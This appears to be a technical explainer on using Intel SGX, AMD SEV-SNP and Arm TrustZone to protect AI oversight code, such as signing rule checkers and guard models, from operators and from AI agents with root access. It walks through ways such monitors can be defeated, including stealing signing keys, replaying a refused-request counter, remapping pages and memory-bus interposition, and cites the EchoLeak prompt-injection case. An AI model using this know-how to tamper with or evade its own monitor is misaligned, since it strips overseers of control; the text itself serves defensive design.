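# Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm TrustZone for isolating safety-critical computation

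## What hardware isolation protects, and from whom

Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm TrustZone are processor features that reserve a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), for code and data. Other software on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or change the contents. Phone makers use TEEs to protect payments and licensed films, and cloud customers use them to keep records private from the company that owns the servers. A TEE could also hold oversight logic, which is code that monitors, filters, approves or records the actions of an AI system, and that neither the AI system nor the machine's operator should be able to alter. One example is a checker that must sign each command before an AI agent may run it.

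On an ordinary computer, such code has no defence against whoever administers the machine. A program's data must be unencrypted in memory while the processor works on it, and IBM's *What is confidential computing?* lists memory dumps and a compromised root user (the administrator account) among the resulting dangers. An administrator can copy the checker's signing key out of memory, swap the program file for one that approves everything, or overwrite a threshold so that no score ever counts as harmful. They can also end the process with one command. Encrypting the disk and the network connection does not help, because the attack targets data in use.

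On a rented server, a hypervisor runs beneath the virtual machines and assigns them memory and processor time. It has the same powers over a whole virtual machine that an administrator has over one program. In *SoK*, a 2024 overview of server TEEs, Li, Yang and colleagues describe the traditional cloud as one in which the provider can inspect and control everything its customers run. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) applies the point to AI agents, whose prompt guards, output classifiers and sandboxes are all software that an adversary with enough privilege at a lower layer can bypass silently. An AI agent could itself be that adversary, because if it gains root on the machine where its own monitor runs, it has the same options as a dishonest employee.

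In a TEE, the processor enforces isolation instead of the operating system. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a TEE by three assurances: outsiders cannot view data in use, cannot add, remove or alter that data, and cannot do the same to the code. Under this definition, outsiders may include other applications, the operating system, the hypervisor, administrators, the infrastructure owner and anyone else with physical access.

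The monitor is thus hard to read or alter, but still easy to switch off. AMD (2020) acknowledges in its white paper on SEV-SNP that a malicious hypervisor can always refuse to run a protected virtual machine, and Li and colleagues find that commercial TEEs generally exclude such denial of service from their threat models. However, a stopped monitor cannot sign anything, and the operator cannot sign in its place. If the AI system's tools require a valid signature, they will therefore stop working when the monitor does.

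Isolating the monitor does not contain the AI system it watches. That system runs elsewhere with its own permissions, and the monitor cannot check actions that never pass through it. Forough and colleagues warn that a boundary around one component does not automatically cover the rest of an agent's pipeline, such as its memory services and tool interfaces.

Isolation also does not make the monitor's judgement correct. A classifier that misses a harmful request in an ordinary process will miss it in a TEE as well. In the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, which Forough and colleagues cite, a single malicious email led Microsoft Copilot to leak sensitive data without any action by the user. The email arrived as ordinary input, so a monitor in a TEE would still have had to recognise the danger from the text.

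### The three technologies

SGX (Software Guard Extensions), which Intel introduced in 2015, protects part of a single process. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) describes it as a way for applications to keep selected code and data in enclaves that even the operating system and hypervisor cannot access. The rest of the program is untrusted. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) explains that code in an enclave cannot make system calls or reach hardware directly, so developers have to split their programs in two. The original version, client SGX, is for consumer processors. In 2021 Intel released server SGX, which has far more protected memory but weaker defences against physical attack.

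SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization-Secure Nested Paging) protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, libraries and applications. AMD introduced plain SEV, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory, in 2016 and added encryption of the processor registers a year later. Both versions assumed that the hypervisor was "benign but vulnerable", meaning that it might have bugs but was not malicious. SEV-SNP drops that assumption and adds protection against tampering with memory. AMD published the design in January 2020, and the first processors to support it, the third generation of the EPYC server line, followed in 2021, according to AMD's *SEV-SNP Overview*. Existing software can run in such a virtual machine largely unchanged, but users must trust everything inside the virtual machine.

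TrustZone divides a chip into a secure world and a normal world. It is the oldest of the three technologies. Arm added it in 2003 to its A-profile, the architecture behind phone processors, according to Mann's (2018) post on Arm's blog, *Architecting a more Secure world with isolation and virtualization*. The main operating system, such as Linux, runs in the normal world, while a small separate operating system runs in the secure world and hosts the protected applications. The division extends beyond the processor to memory, bus traffic, interrupts and peripherals, which neither SGX nor SEV-SNP does in this form. In its white paper on TrustZone, Arm (2009) describes the aim as letting a device keep a feature-rich, open operating system while sensitive data stays safe whatever that system does. Li and colleagues leave TrustZone out of their overview because Arm did not design it for rented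 servers and because a remote user cannot verify what the secure world started with.

Intel and Arm have since brought out TDX and CCA, which, like SEV-SNP, protect whole virtual machines.

### Terms

The **host** is everything outside the TEE that runs the machine: the operating system, the hypervisor, the board firmware and the people who administer them. Under SEV-SNP, the operating system inside the protected virtual machine is not part of the host.

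The **trusted computing base** (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the protection. Li and colleagues divide it into what the manufacturer supplies, such as the processor and its microcode, and what the software developer brings into the TEE. A smaller TCB usually means fewer bugs, but they caution that TCB sizes are hard to compare across products because most commercial designs are closed.

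A **measurement** is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of the code and initial data loaded into a TEE. Anyone with the same files can compute the expected value, and changing a single byte changes it. The measurement covers only the initial state, so it does not reflect what happens to the program afterwards.

In **remote attestation**, the hardware signs a measurement of what the TEE loaded. A remote verifier checks the signature, compares the measurement with the value it expects and decides whether to trust the code. An auditor in another country could use this to confirm that a company runs the agreed version of a rule checker, provided the chain of signatures leads back to the chip's manufacturer.

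**Confidentiality**, one of three guarantees about memory, means that nobody outside the TEE can learn the memory's contents. Encryption protects the contents from someone who reads the memory chips, and access checks in the processor can protect them from other software.

**Integrity** means an outsider cannot change the contents without detection. Encryption alone does not ensure this, because an attacker who cannot read a block can still overwrite it with junk, and the program may then behave unpredictably.

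**Freshness** means that a read returns the latest value written. Suppose a monitor suspends an AI agent after ten refused requests and keeps the count in memory. In a replay attack, an attacker who recorded the encrypted block when the count was two can put it back when the count reaches nine, without knowing the key or forging anything. AMD treats replay as one kind of integrity attack and covers both integrity and freshness with the rule that a virtual machine reading a private page must get the value it last wrote, or an error. The two are still worth distinguishing because a product can detect foreign data and yet accept its own old data.

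### Four attackers and what the vendors claim

The weakest attacker is a program without special rights, such as another application on the same machine. The next weakest is a compromised operating system, where malware or an AI agent with root access controls the kernel.

A hostile hypervisor or operator controls all the software on the host. Li and colleagues assume this attacker can start, pause and destroy TEEs at will, rearrange memory and decide when each program runs. The strongest of the four attackers is a person with physical access, who can open the case and touch the memory modules.

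| Attacker | SGX | SEV-SNP | TrustZone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | Resists | Resists programs outside the virtual machine | Resists programs in the normal world |
| Compromised operating system | Resists | Resists the host's system; trusts the one inside | Resists the normal world's system; trusts the secure world's |
| Hostile hypervisor or operator | Resists, except for refusal to run | Resists, except for refusal to run | Resists a normal-world hypervisor; trusts whoever supplies the secure world's software |
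| Person with physical access | Partial | Partial: memory read offline, but not live attacks on the memory bus | Laboratory attacks excluded; the rest depends on the device |

These are design claims, and AMD's white paper opens with a notice that every description in it is a goal, not a guarantee. The claims also exclude most side channels, which leak information through timing, power use or patterns of memory access. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives an example that is relevant to any monitor with a signing key. If the signing routine performs an extra addition for each 1 in the key, its power consumption reveals the key bit by bit. It is up to the programmer to prevent this leak by adding a dummy addition for each 0.

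WikiChip Fuse's *Arm Introduces Its Confidential Compute Architecture* confirms that TrustZone shields the secure world from a hypervisor in the normal world. But an operator who can install his own secure-world software does not need to attack that world, and Ménétrey and colleagues note that TrustZone on phone-class processors has no built-in attestation that would let an outsider detect such software. For oversight, the protection listed in the hypervisor row is therefore more reliable against an intruder on the device than against the device's maker.

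The claims are weakest against attackers with physical access. Arm sorts attacks into "hack" attacks, which use only software, "shack" attacks, which use equipment from an electronics shop, and "lab" attacks, which use tools such as electron microscopes. It places lab attacks outside TrustZone's protection. A shack attacker can probe the lines between chips or connect to a debug port, and Arm lets the device's designer decide how much to defend against such attacks.

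For SGX on server processors, Intel claims partial confidentiality against physical attackers. It says the encryption holds if an attacker sees the encrypted memory once, for example by removing a module and reading it elsewhere, but not if the attacker watches the memory change. Intel claims no protection against physical replay, and at best partial integrity, in an optional mode. AMD's claims are nearly the same. AMD says its technology can block offline reading of memory chips, but it excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine because it considers them very complex and demanding in access and resources.

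Two teams have since carried out such attacks on SGX using an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket. Intel acknowledged that their methods could reach even the keys that sign attestations, but said that the attacks were outside the boundary of protection. After a further attack on newer DDR5 memory, Intel (2025) said that its position had not changed, and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), said that it planned no mitigation. On this point, the products fall short of the industry's own description of confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium had listed bus monitoring among the basic physical attacks within scope, though it allowed that vendors differ in how far they go.

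The gap matters more for oversight than for ordinary cloud use. A hospital that rents a server worries mainly about a bug or a curious administrator at the provider, and the data centre's physical security covers much of the remaining risk. When an AI company runs a monitor in its own data centre and wants to convince outsiders that it has not tampered with it, the company is both the operator and the party with physical access.

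### Three example loads

Oversight logic ranges from a few hundred rules to a full language model, and a technology that suits one may be useless for another. The comparison therefore uses three hypothetical workloads, whose sizes are assumed and do not describe any particular product.

- The rule checker takes up 4 MB, including a signing key. It compares each proposed action with a fixed list of rules and signs those that pass.
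- The classifier has 100 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each they take up 100 MB. It gives each input or output a score for harmfulness.
- The guard model is a language model that reads another model's conversations and judges them. It has 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 16 GB for the weights alone; running it takes further memory for intermediate results.

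The guard model is 160 times the size of the classifier and 4,000 times that of the rule checker. The three also differ in what an attacker would want from them. Anyone who steals the rule checker's key can sign approvals without the checker, so a single breach of confidentiality defeats it. The classifier and the guard model depend more on integrity, since altering a few weights or shifting a threshold can make them miss a chosen kind of request. Keeping their weights secret still has some value, because an attacker with a copy can try out wordings in private until one gets through.

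## How each technology enforces its boundary

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses using page tables. These tables map memory in blocks called pages, usually 4 KB each. The operating system writes the page tables. For virtual machines, the hypervisor adds a second set, the nested page tables, which determine where each virtual machine's memory sits in physical memory. Whoever controls the tables can normally read any page on the machine or redirect a program's address to a different page.

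SGX, SEV-SNP and TrustZone all let the host control its page tables, but add a check that those tables cannot override. If an administrator with full control of the host finds the page that holds the rule checker's signing key and tries to read it, each technology stops the attempt at a different point.

### SGX

SGX keeps enclave pages in a reserved portion of memory, the enclave page cache (EPC). The processor tracks these pages in the enclave page cache map (EPCM), which software cannot access. For each page, the EPCM records whether the page is valid, which enclave owns it, the virtual address where the enclave may use it, its type, and whether the enclave may read, write or execute it (Intel, 2023).

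The administrator's code, running in the kernel, reads an address that its page tables map to the key's page. The processor translates the address, finds that the physical address lies in the enclave page cache (EPC) and that the core is not running enclave code, and alters the access. Depending on the processor, a read may return all ones or encrypted data, and the processor may drop a write or raise a hardware error later. The administrator does not get the key and may not see an error.

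The processor also checks the enclave's own accesses, because the kernel still writes the page tables that the enclave uses. If the rule checker keeps forbidden commands on one page and permitted commands on another, a hostile kernel could swap the two in its tables so that the checker approves what it should block. To prevent this, the processor checks that the page's EPCM entry assigns it to the running enclave, records the same virtual address as the one in use, and permits that kind of access. The swapped pages fail the address check, which causes a page fault.

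According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)*, EPCM permissions can only add restrictions to those in the page tables. The kernel therefore cannot make a read-only rule list writable, although it can stop the checker by withdrawing access. According to the same document, the processor may invalidate all EPCM entries at any time. A monitor that keeps its count of refused requests only in enclave memory could therefore lose that count.

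Translating addresses is slow, so the processor stores recent translations in a small cache and runs SGX's checks when it adds a new one. It flushes these translations whenever it enters or leaves an enclave, so that the kernel cannot later use one that passed the checks for the enclave. The processor then has to translate addresses again, which makes frequent crossings slow.

The kernel also builds the enclave. For each page, it supplies the contents, virtual address and permissions. The processor records the address and permissions in the EPCM and adds them to a running hash that becomes the measurement. A separate instruction adds the contents to the hash, 256 bytes at a time, so the kernel must run it 16,384 times to cover the 4 MB rule checker. If the kernel loads an altered page, the measurement changes. Once the enclave is complete, the kernel can no longer add pages this way. Newer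 processors let it add empty pages to a running enclave, but the enclave must accept each one before it can be used.

The enclave's code and data are unencrypted before loading, so anyone with the file can read them. The file therefore cannot contain the signing key, and the checker has to generate the key inside the enclave or receive it over a secure channel after loading.

To have a command checked, the program that controls the AI agent places the command in ordinary memory and runs SGX's EENTER instruction. It must supply the address of a thread control structure, a page inside the enclave that fixes where execution starts. The processor checks that no other thread is using this structure, flushes cached address translations, switches to enclave mode and jumps to the fixed starting point. A caller therefore cannot skip the rule check and jump straight to the signing routine.

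Once inside the enclave, the checker can read and write the ordinary memory of its own process, but it cannot execute code there. It should copy the command into the enclave before checking it, because the host could otherwise change it between the check and the signature. The checker then writes the signature to ordinary memory and runs EEXIT, which returns control to the program outside. EEXIT does not clear the processor's registers, which hold the values it is currently using, so the checker must erase any secrets from them before exiting.

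**Interrupts.** An interrupt may arrive while the checker is computing a signature, with parts of the key in the registers. Before the kernel's interrupt handler runs, the processor saves the registers to an area inside the enclave and replaces their contents with fixed values. Intel calls this an asynchronous enclave exit. The ERESUME instruction later restores the registers and continues the computation.

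If a page fault caused the exit, the processor also clears the lowest 12 bits of the address it reports, so the address identifies the page the enclave touched but not the byte. The page alone can reveal something about the computation, and a hostile kernel can cause such faults deliberately. The AEX-Notify extension lets an enclave run its own code after an interruption, before it resumes its work.

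Ordinary programs use system calls to have the kernel open files or send data. A system call switches the processor into kernel mode, but SGX enclave code may run only in user mode. The SYSCALL instruction therefore raises an error inside an enclave, as do the instructions for direct input and output. CPUID, which programs use to look up the processor's features, is also unavailable. To read a file, the enclave has to exit and leave the system call to the untrusted part of the program, which may return false data.

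If the developer permits it, an enclave can run in debug mode, which suspends these protections by letting special instructions read and write the enclave's data from outside. The enclave's attestation includes this setting, and a verifier should reject any monitor that runs in debug mode.

### SEV-SNP

Under SEV-SNP, the hypervisor still decides which physical pages a virtual machine gets, but the processor checks those decisions against the reverse map table (RMP). Asad, McClurg and Woodhead's *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer from the vendor Confidential.ai, describes the table as having one 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page, or about 4 GB per terabyte of memory. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, which of that machine's addresses it should map to, and whether the machine has accepted it.

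The administrator now controls the hypervisor and tries to overwrite the page that holds the signing key. The processor translates the address and then looks up the physical page in the reverse map table (RMP). If the page does not belong to the hypervisor, the write causes a page fault, as AMD's *SEV SNP Confidential Guest Services with SVSM* (2022) shows.

The processor does not check the hypervisor's reads against the reverse map table (RMP), because encryption protects the contents. The administrator can read the page but gets only ciphertext, and an optional feature on recent processors hides even that. The processor also checks writes by unprotected virtual machines against the RMP, so SEV-SNP slows down customers who do not use it. AMD (2026) has specified an addition, RMPOPT, to reduce this slowdown.

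A hypervisor could also leave the original page alone and redirect the virtual machine to another one. Suppose it wants the classifier to read altered weights:

1. The hypervisor assigns a new page to the virtual machine, at the same address as the old page. The RMP always marks a newly assigned page as not validated.
2. It changes the nested page tables so that the address leads to the new page.
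3. The classifier reads the address. The owner and address match the RMP entry, but the page lacks validation, so the processor raises an exception inside the virtual machine.
4. The virtual machine's kernel has already validated this address once. It can infer that someone has replaced the page, and should stop.

In SEV-SNP, only the virtual machine can mark a page as validated (AMD, 2022). It does so with the PVALIDATE instruction, normally when it first receives the page. If the hypervisor redirects the address to a page recorded with a different owner or address, without updating that record, the hardware's check of the record fails immediately.

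This protection depends on the kernel inside the virtual machine responding correctly to the exception. Asad and colleagues warn that the kernel must never validate the same address twice. If it responded by validating the new page, it would accept the altered weights, and the hypervisor could then switch between the two pages at will. The check also fails if an attacker can corrupt the RMP.

**Entry and exit.** The hypervisor starts or resumes the virtual machine with the VMRUN instruction. The processor loads the machine's registers from an encrypted save area and runs its code until an interrupt or another event requires the hypervisor. The processor then encrypts the registers, writes them back to the save area and returns control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor can read the reason for the exit but not the registers, and the RMP prevents it from writing to the save area. The virtual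 machine resumes where it stopped, whereas an enclave starts at a fixed entry point each time. Commands for the rule checker arrive as network traffic or through shared memory.

The virtual machine still needs the hypervisor for devices and some processor services. Ordinarily, the hypervisor reads the details of a request from the virtual machine's registers. Under SEV-SNP, an instruction that needs the hypervisor raises an exception inside the virtual machine. The guest kernel then writes the necessary values to the guest-hypervisor communication block, a page that both sides can access, and calls the hypervisor.

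The kernel should copy the hypervisor's answer into private memory before using it, because the hypervisor can still change the shared page. The kernel can check some answers, such as the reported processor features, which it compares with a list in the measured launch. It has no such reference for data from a disk or network, so the software must protect that data with its own encryption. The virtual machine marks pages as shared by setting a bit in its own page tables. The hypervisor cannot override this setting, but the RMP does not protect shared pages.

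The hypervisor could also send false interrupts to disrupt the virtual machine. SEV-SNP has an optional mode that limits the hypervisor to one type of signal. When the virtual machine receives this signal, it checks a queue to identify the event. The hypervisor can still delay the signal.

**Privilege levels.** An attacker who takes over the operating system inside a confidential virtual machine normally controls any monitor running on that operating system. To limit this risk, SEV-SNP divides the virtual machine into four virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs), numbered from 0, the most privileged, to 3. The reverse map table (RMP) stores separate read, write and execute permissions for each level. Code can grant permissions only to less privileged levels, and only permissions it has itself.

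These levels are independent of the usual division between the kernel and user programs. A kernel at level 2 has full control over its own programs, but it cannot read a page that level 0 has kept for itself. In a common arrangement, a small program called the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) runs at level 0 and the main operating system runs at level 2. The SVSM validates pages for the operating system, since only level 0 may do so. Other deployments omit the SVSM and run the operating system at level 0. This is simpler, but an attacker who exploits a kernel bug can then access everything in the virtual machine.

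Asad and colleagues mention that the levels could be used to protect a security monitor from a compromised kernel. For instance, the rule checker could run at level 0, with an AI agent and its Linux system at level 2 of the same virtual machine. The agent could not read the signing key, even with root access. This arrangement would suit the guard model less well, because it would bring a lot of software into the most privileged level.

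The hypervisor still decides when each level runs, and it could return control to the main operating system without running the SVSM. To detect this, the operating system sets a flag with each request, and the SVSM clears it when it has finished. If the flag is still set when control returns, the operating system has to repeat the request.

### TrustZone

TrustZone's main check is on the bus that connects the processor core to memory and devices. Arm's 2009 white paper describes a non-secure (NS) bit that accompanies every read and write on this bus. The paper compares it to a 33rd address bit on a 32-bit chip, because it gives the secure and normal worlds separate address spaces. The processor always marks normal-world accesses as non-secure, whatever the page tables contain, so normal-world software cannot read secure memory. Secure-world software can choose either setting, so it can also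 read normal-world memory.

An administrator with root access to Linux in TrustZone's normal world can map the physical address of a signing key in secure memory into the kernel's page tables. The processor translates the address and sends out a read marked as non-secure. The TrustZone address space controller, which sits between the bus and the memory chips, divides memory into regions and records which of them are secure. It blocks the read because the key is in a secure region. Depending on the chip's design, the processor then receives an error or the access fails silently. Linux also cannot read the key from the processor's caches, because they store each piece of data with an NS bit that marks it as secure or non-secure.

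In TrustZone, software in the secure world sets up the memory regions, usually while the device starts. The controller that enforces them is a separate component that chip designers may leave out, and a mistake in its configuration can expose secure memory. Two devices with the same Arm processor may therefore protect different things. The NS (non-secure) bit also lets a chip restrict access to peripherals.

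**Entry and exit.** In TrustZone, a Linux program cannot enter the secure world directly. It passes its request to a kernel driver, which runs the secure monitor call (SMC) instruction. The processor then jumps to the monitor, a small, highly privileged program that manages the switch between worlds. The monitor saves the normal world's registers, changes the processor's security state, restores the secure world's registers and starts the operating system there. That operating system passes the request to the rule checker. The checker's signature returns through another monitor call.

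Because the request goes through the Linux kernel, a compromised kernel can discard it. However, chip designers can route selected interrupts directly to the monitor, so that a secure timer, for example, starts the rule checker in the secure world at regular intervals without a request from Linux.

TrustZone's NS bit distinguishes only two worlds, secure and non-secure. A phone may hold a payment application, a film-licensing application and a rule checker in its secure world, and the address space controller cannot tell them apart. The secure world's operating system has to isolate them with its own page tables, much as Linux separates ordinary programs. An attacker who exploits the film-licensing application and then a flaw in that operating system can read the rule checker's key. In SGX, by contrast, the processor protects each enclave from every other enclave.

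Arm introduced a partial remedy in version 8.4 of its architecture, as Mann describes in a 2018 post on Arm's blog. That version adds support for a hypervisor in the secure world, which can place several trusted operating systems in separate partitions. A flaw in one operating system then no longer exposes the others by itself, but they all depend on the hypervisor.

**Cortex-M.** The description so far applies to Cortex-A, Arm's processors for phones and other devices that run a full operating system. Cortex-M processors are for microcontrollers, the small chips in sensors, motors and household devices. They lack the hardware for virtual addresses, and TrustZone works differently on the Cortex-M processors that have it. Each address belongs to a secure or non-secure region, and the processor's current world depends on the region whose code it is running. A unit inside the processor checks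 each access against these regions, and controllers on the bus can also protect memory and devices.

Cortex-M switches between worlds without a monitor program. Non-secure code calls a secure function much like any other function, but the call must land in a marked region, on an instruction called a secure gateway. Any other entry causes a fault. Like SGX's fixed starting point, this prevents a caller from jumping into the middle of the signing routine. If a non-secure interrupt arrives while secure code is running, the processor saves and clears the registers itself. Switching this way is much faster than going through a monitor, so it suits small controllers that must react within a fixed time.

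### Changes to existing software

The rule checker suits SGX because it takes a command and returns a signature, with few system calls needed in between. Its developers would move the rules and the signing code into the enclave, define the calls that cross the boundary, and check every value from outside. The guard model is harder to split because software for running language models relies on files, threads and large libraries. A library operating system such as Gramine can handle many system calls inside the enclave, so that largely unmodified programs can run there, but it adds code inside the boundary.

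SEV-SNP relies mainly on support from the operating system and hypervisor. The guard model can run on a normal Linux system if the kernel supports SEV-SNP. Some optional features need separate kernel support. If the hypervisor enables one that the kernel doesn't support, the virtual machine will not start, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption*.

Hypervisors have also needed changes. In AMD's example, a virtual machine marks a 2 MB page as private, then makes one 4 KB part of it shared. If the hypervisor still treats the whole area as one large page, its write to the shared part fails, and it must split the page before continuing.

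Existing Linux programs run unchanged with TrustZone, but developers must write a new version of a monitor to run it in the secure world. They usually write it for the programming interface of a particular trusted operating system, often one based on the GlobalPlatform standard, and add a client program on the Linux side. They typically also need the device maker's cooperation, because the maker controls what the secure world will load. On Cortex-M, they must divide the firmware into secure and non-secure parts.

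| Technology | Unit protected | What checks access | Separate TEEs possible | Changes to existing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | Part of one process | Processor, using the EPCM | No fixed number; the EPC limits how many fit | Split the program, or add a library operating system |
| SEV-SNP | Whole virtual machine | Processor, using the RMP; encryption protects against reads | Typically a few hundred active at once; up to four privilege levels in each | Few or none to applications; kernel and hypervisor need support |
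| TrustZone on Cortex-A | Secure world | Address space controller, using the NS bit | One secure world; several partitions with a secure hypervisor | Write a trusted application and a client for it |
| TrustZone on Cortex-M | Secure regions of memory | Processor and controllers on the bus | One secure world | Divide the firmware into two parts |

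## How much memory each can protect, and how it is encrypted

SGX can protect up to 512 GB of memory per processor on servers but only 128 or 256 MB on client machines, a limit that many descriptions still give for all of SGX. SEV-SNP can protect nearly all the memory in a machine, while TrustZone devices usually set aside only tens of megabytes. Intel made SGX's protected memory, the enclave page cache (EPC), larger on servers by giving up part of the encryption's protection against physical attack.

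### SGX capacity

On client SGX, the firmware reserves a region of memory at startup. If the region is 128 MB, enclave pages get 96 MB of it, according to Intel's *Unable to Find the Size of Enclave Page Cache (EPC)*, and the sample machine in that article reports 93 MB. The rest is overhead, including the data the processor uses to check enclave pages. Some platforms reserve 256 MB instead.

All enclaves on the machine share the enclave page cache (EPC). On Linux, an enclave can be larger than the EPC, because the kernel can move encrypted pages out to ordinary memory and bring them back when needed. This process, called paging, is slow. On Windows, the size of the EPC is a hard limit.

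The names client SGX and server SGX come from *SecScale* (2024), which proposes a TEE that scales to servers. An Intel support article, last reviewed in June 2026, lists the server limits by processor generation. The figures for the smaller Xeon E and Xeon D lines come from Intel's list of processors with SGX.

| Processors | Maximum EPC |
|---|---|
| Client SGX with 128 MB reserved | 96 MB |
| Xeon E-2300 series, for entry-level servers | 512 MB |
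| Xeon D-1700, D-1800, D-2700 and D-2800 | 64 GB |
| 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable | Up to 512 GB per socket, 1 TB on two sockets |
| 4th-generation Xeon Scalable | 512 or 128 GB, depending on the model |
| 5th-generation Xeon Scalable | 512, 128 or 64 GB, depending on the model |
| Xeon 6 | 512 GB per socket, 1 TB on two sockets |

A particular server may offer much less EPC than its generation's maximum, because the size also depends on the firmware settings. *Benchmarking Analytical Query Processing in Intel SGXv2* (Lutsch, El-Hindi and colleagues, 2024) used a third-generation Xeon machine with 64 GB of EPC per socket. *Adaptive and Efficient Dynamic Memory Management for Hardware Enclaves* (Dhanraj, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) used a machine of the same generation with about 4 GB. The 16 GB guard model would fit in the first machine's EPC but not the second's, so anyone renting a server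 for it should ask how much EPC is configured.

### From a hash tree to AES-XTS

Client SGX encrypts memory with a unit beside the memory controller, which Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, describes in detail. The engine works on blocks of 64 bytes, called cache lines. Suppose a monitor raises its count of refused requests from two to three, and the processor writes the new value to memory:

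1. The engine increases a counter that belongs to this cache line.
2. It encrypts the line using the counter and the line's address. Even if the count had stayed the same, the ciphertext would be different from before.
3. It computes a tag, a short code that depends on the ciphertext, the counter, the address and a secret key.
4. It writes the ciphertext, the tag and the counter to memory.

The tag exposes any change to the line but does not prevent replay by itself, because an attacker could restore an old line along with its old tag and counter. The engine therefore groups the counters and gives each group its own tag, which depends on another counter one level up. These levels form a tree, and the counters at the top never leave the processor chip. To replay an old counter, the attacker would have to restore every counter above it, including the ones on the chip. Engineers usually call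 this structure a hash tree, although Intel's version uses keyed tags instead of plain hashes.

When the monitor reads its count, the engine checks the line and the counters above it. If a check fails, the engine discards the data and locks the memory controller, which hangs the machine until someone restarts it. Tampering can therefore stop the monitor, but cannot make it continue with a false count.

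Gueron explains why SGX needed freshness as well as integrity. Without freshness, an attacker could load a forged enclave, record its encrypted code, then load the genuine enclave and write the recording over it. The forged code would run while the processor still reported the genuine enclave's measurement. In an oversight setting, the verifier would see the measurement of the agreed rule checker while a different program signed the approvals.

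*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why Intel dropped the tree for servers. SGX's designers had expected small enclaves, but customers began to put whole applications into them. To cover more memory, the tree needs either more counters stored on the chip, in proportion to the protected memory, or more levels, each of which multiplies the protected memory by eight.

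Growing from 128 MB to 512 GB, a factor of 4,096, would add four levels to the tree. Each added level can require another memory read before the processor can use the data, although caching avoids some of these reads. The tree also takes up memory. Client SGX loses a quarter of its reserved region to overhead, and at that rate a 512 GB region would lose 128 GB.

Server SGX instead uses AES-XTS encryption, which needs no counters or tags. The engine encrypts each 16-byte block with a key and a value derived from the block's address. The same data therefore produces different ciphertext at different addresses, but always the same ciphertext when it is rewritten to the same address. The processor has nothing extra to fetch, so the only added delay is the small one from the encryption itself.

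This change lets someone with physical access tamper with the monitor's count of refused requests. If they put back the block recorded when the count was two, it decrypts correctly to two. If they write random data, it decrypts to junk, which the monitor treats as its count. They can also tell when a value returns to an earlier one, because the old ciphertext reappears. Intel suggests that programs mix new random data into sensitive values each time they write them. This makes the ciphertext harder to interpret, but it takes more memory and does not stop replay.

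The old integrity tree had also blocked some software attacks, so Intel had to find another way to block them. The main concern was aliasing, where two addresses refer to the same location in the memory chips. SGX uses the address to decide whether an access touches the EPC. A hostile kernel that found a second address for an enclave page, outside the EPC, could use it to bypass the check.

Server memory has spare bits for error correction, and Johnson and colleagues describe how Intel uses one of them to mark each cache line that SGX has written. If ordinary software reads a marked line, it gets a fixed value. If an enclave reads an unmarked line, the system treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The mark cannot be used to detect two addresses inside the EPC that refer to the same memory location, so trusted firmware searches for these at startup.

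On servers with two processors, enclave data may also cross the link between them. Intel kept the full protection for this traffic, which the hardware encrypts and checks for integrity and freshness. When the same data is stored in memory modules, it is encrypted but not checked for integrity or freshness.

### What the encryption guarantees

Intel's support article calls the EPC "integrity-protected", even on processors that use AES-XTS. But *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) lists server SGX as having confidentiality but neither integrity nor freshness. The table in *BadRAM* is about the encryption, and AES-XTS has no tag that could reveal a change. Intel's phrase makes sense only if it includes the access checks that keep other software from writing to enclave memory.

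Intel's technical paper on memory protection lists software attacks and physical attacks separately, and Intel claims integrity and replay protection in the standard mode only against software attacks. Memory in this mode can therefore be called "integrity-protected" against an administrator who controls the host remotely, but not against one who can put hardware between the processor and its memory.

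Intel offers a stronger optional mode on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. This mode stores a short tag with each cache line. Intel's paper gives the tag's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others. The tag depends on the ciphertext and the address, so it can expose data that has been altered or moved from another address. It does not depend on a counter, so an old line with its old tag still passes the check. The tag also uses space otherwise available for error correction, which makes the memory somewhat less reliable.

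SEV-SNP works similarly. Each virtual machine has its own key, which comes from a hardware random number generator and stays in registers that software cannot read, according to AMD's white paper. SEV-SNP encrypts memory with AES-XEX, which is closely related to AES-XTS, and newer EPYC processors use AES-XTS with 256-bit keys. It has no integrity tags or integrity tree. The reverse map table (RMP) stops the hypervisor from changing or replaying private memory, but it cannot detect changes made directly in the memory modules.

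TrustZone's base design does not encrypt memory. The address space controller keeps normal-world software out of secure memory, but someone who can read the memory chips directly can read a signing key stored there. Some chip designers add encryption or keep the most sensitive data in a small memory on the processor chip, but a chip with TrustZone may have neither protection.

In the table, a "software" attacker controls the host's software or, for TrustZone, the normal world's software. A "physical" attacker can read or change the memory itself. The entries are design claims.

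| Technology | Encryption | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client SGX | AES in counter mode, with tags and a tree | Software and physical | Software and physical | Software and physical |
| Server SGX | AES-XTS | Software; physical only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once | Software; physical in part with the optional tags | Software only |
| SEV-SNP | AES-XEX or AES-XTS | Software; physical for memory read offline | Software only | Software only |
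| TrustZone | None in the base design | Software only | Software only | Software only |

Newer technologies do not restore all the guarantees that server SGX lost. De Meulemeester and colleagues credit Intel TDX with integrity but not freshness, and Arm CCA with neither. They conclude that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned strong cryptography for memory. Of these designs, only client SGX still provides confidentiality, integrity and freshness against a physical attacker, and its protected memory is only large enough for small monitors.

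### SEV-SNP and TrustZone capacity

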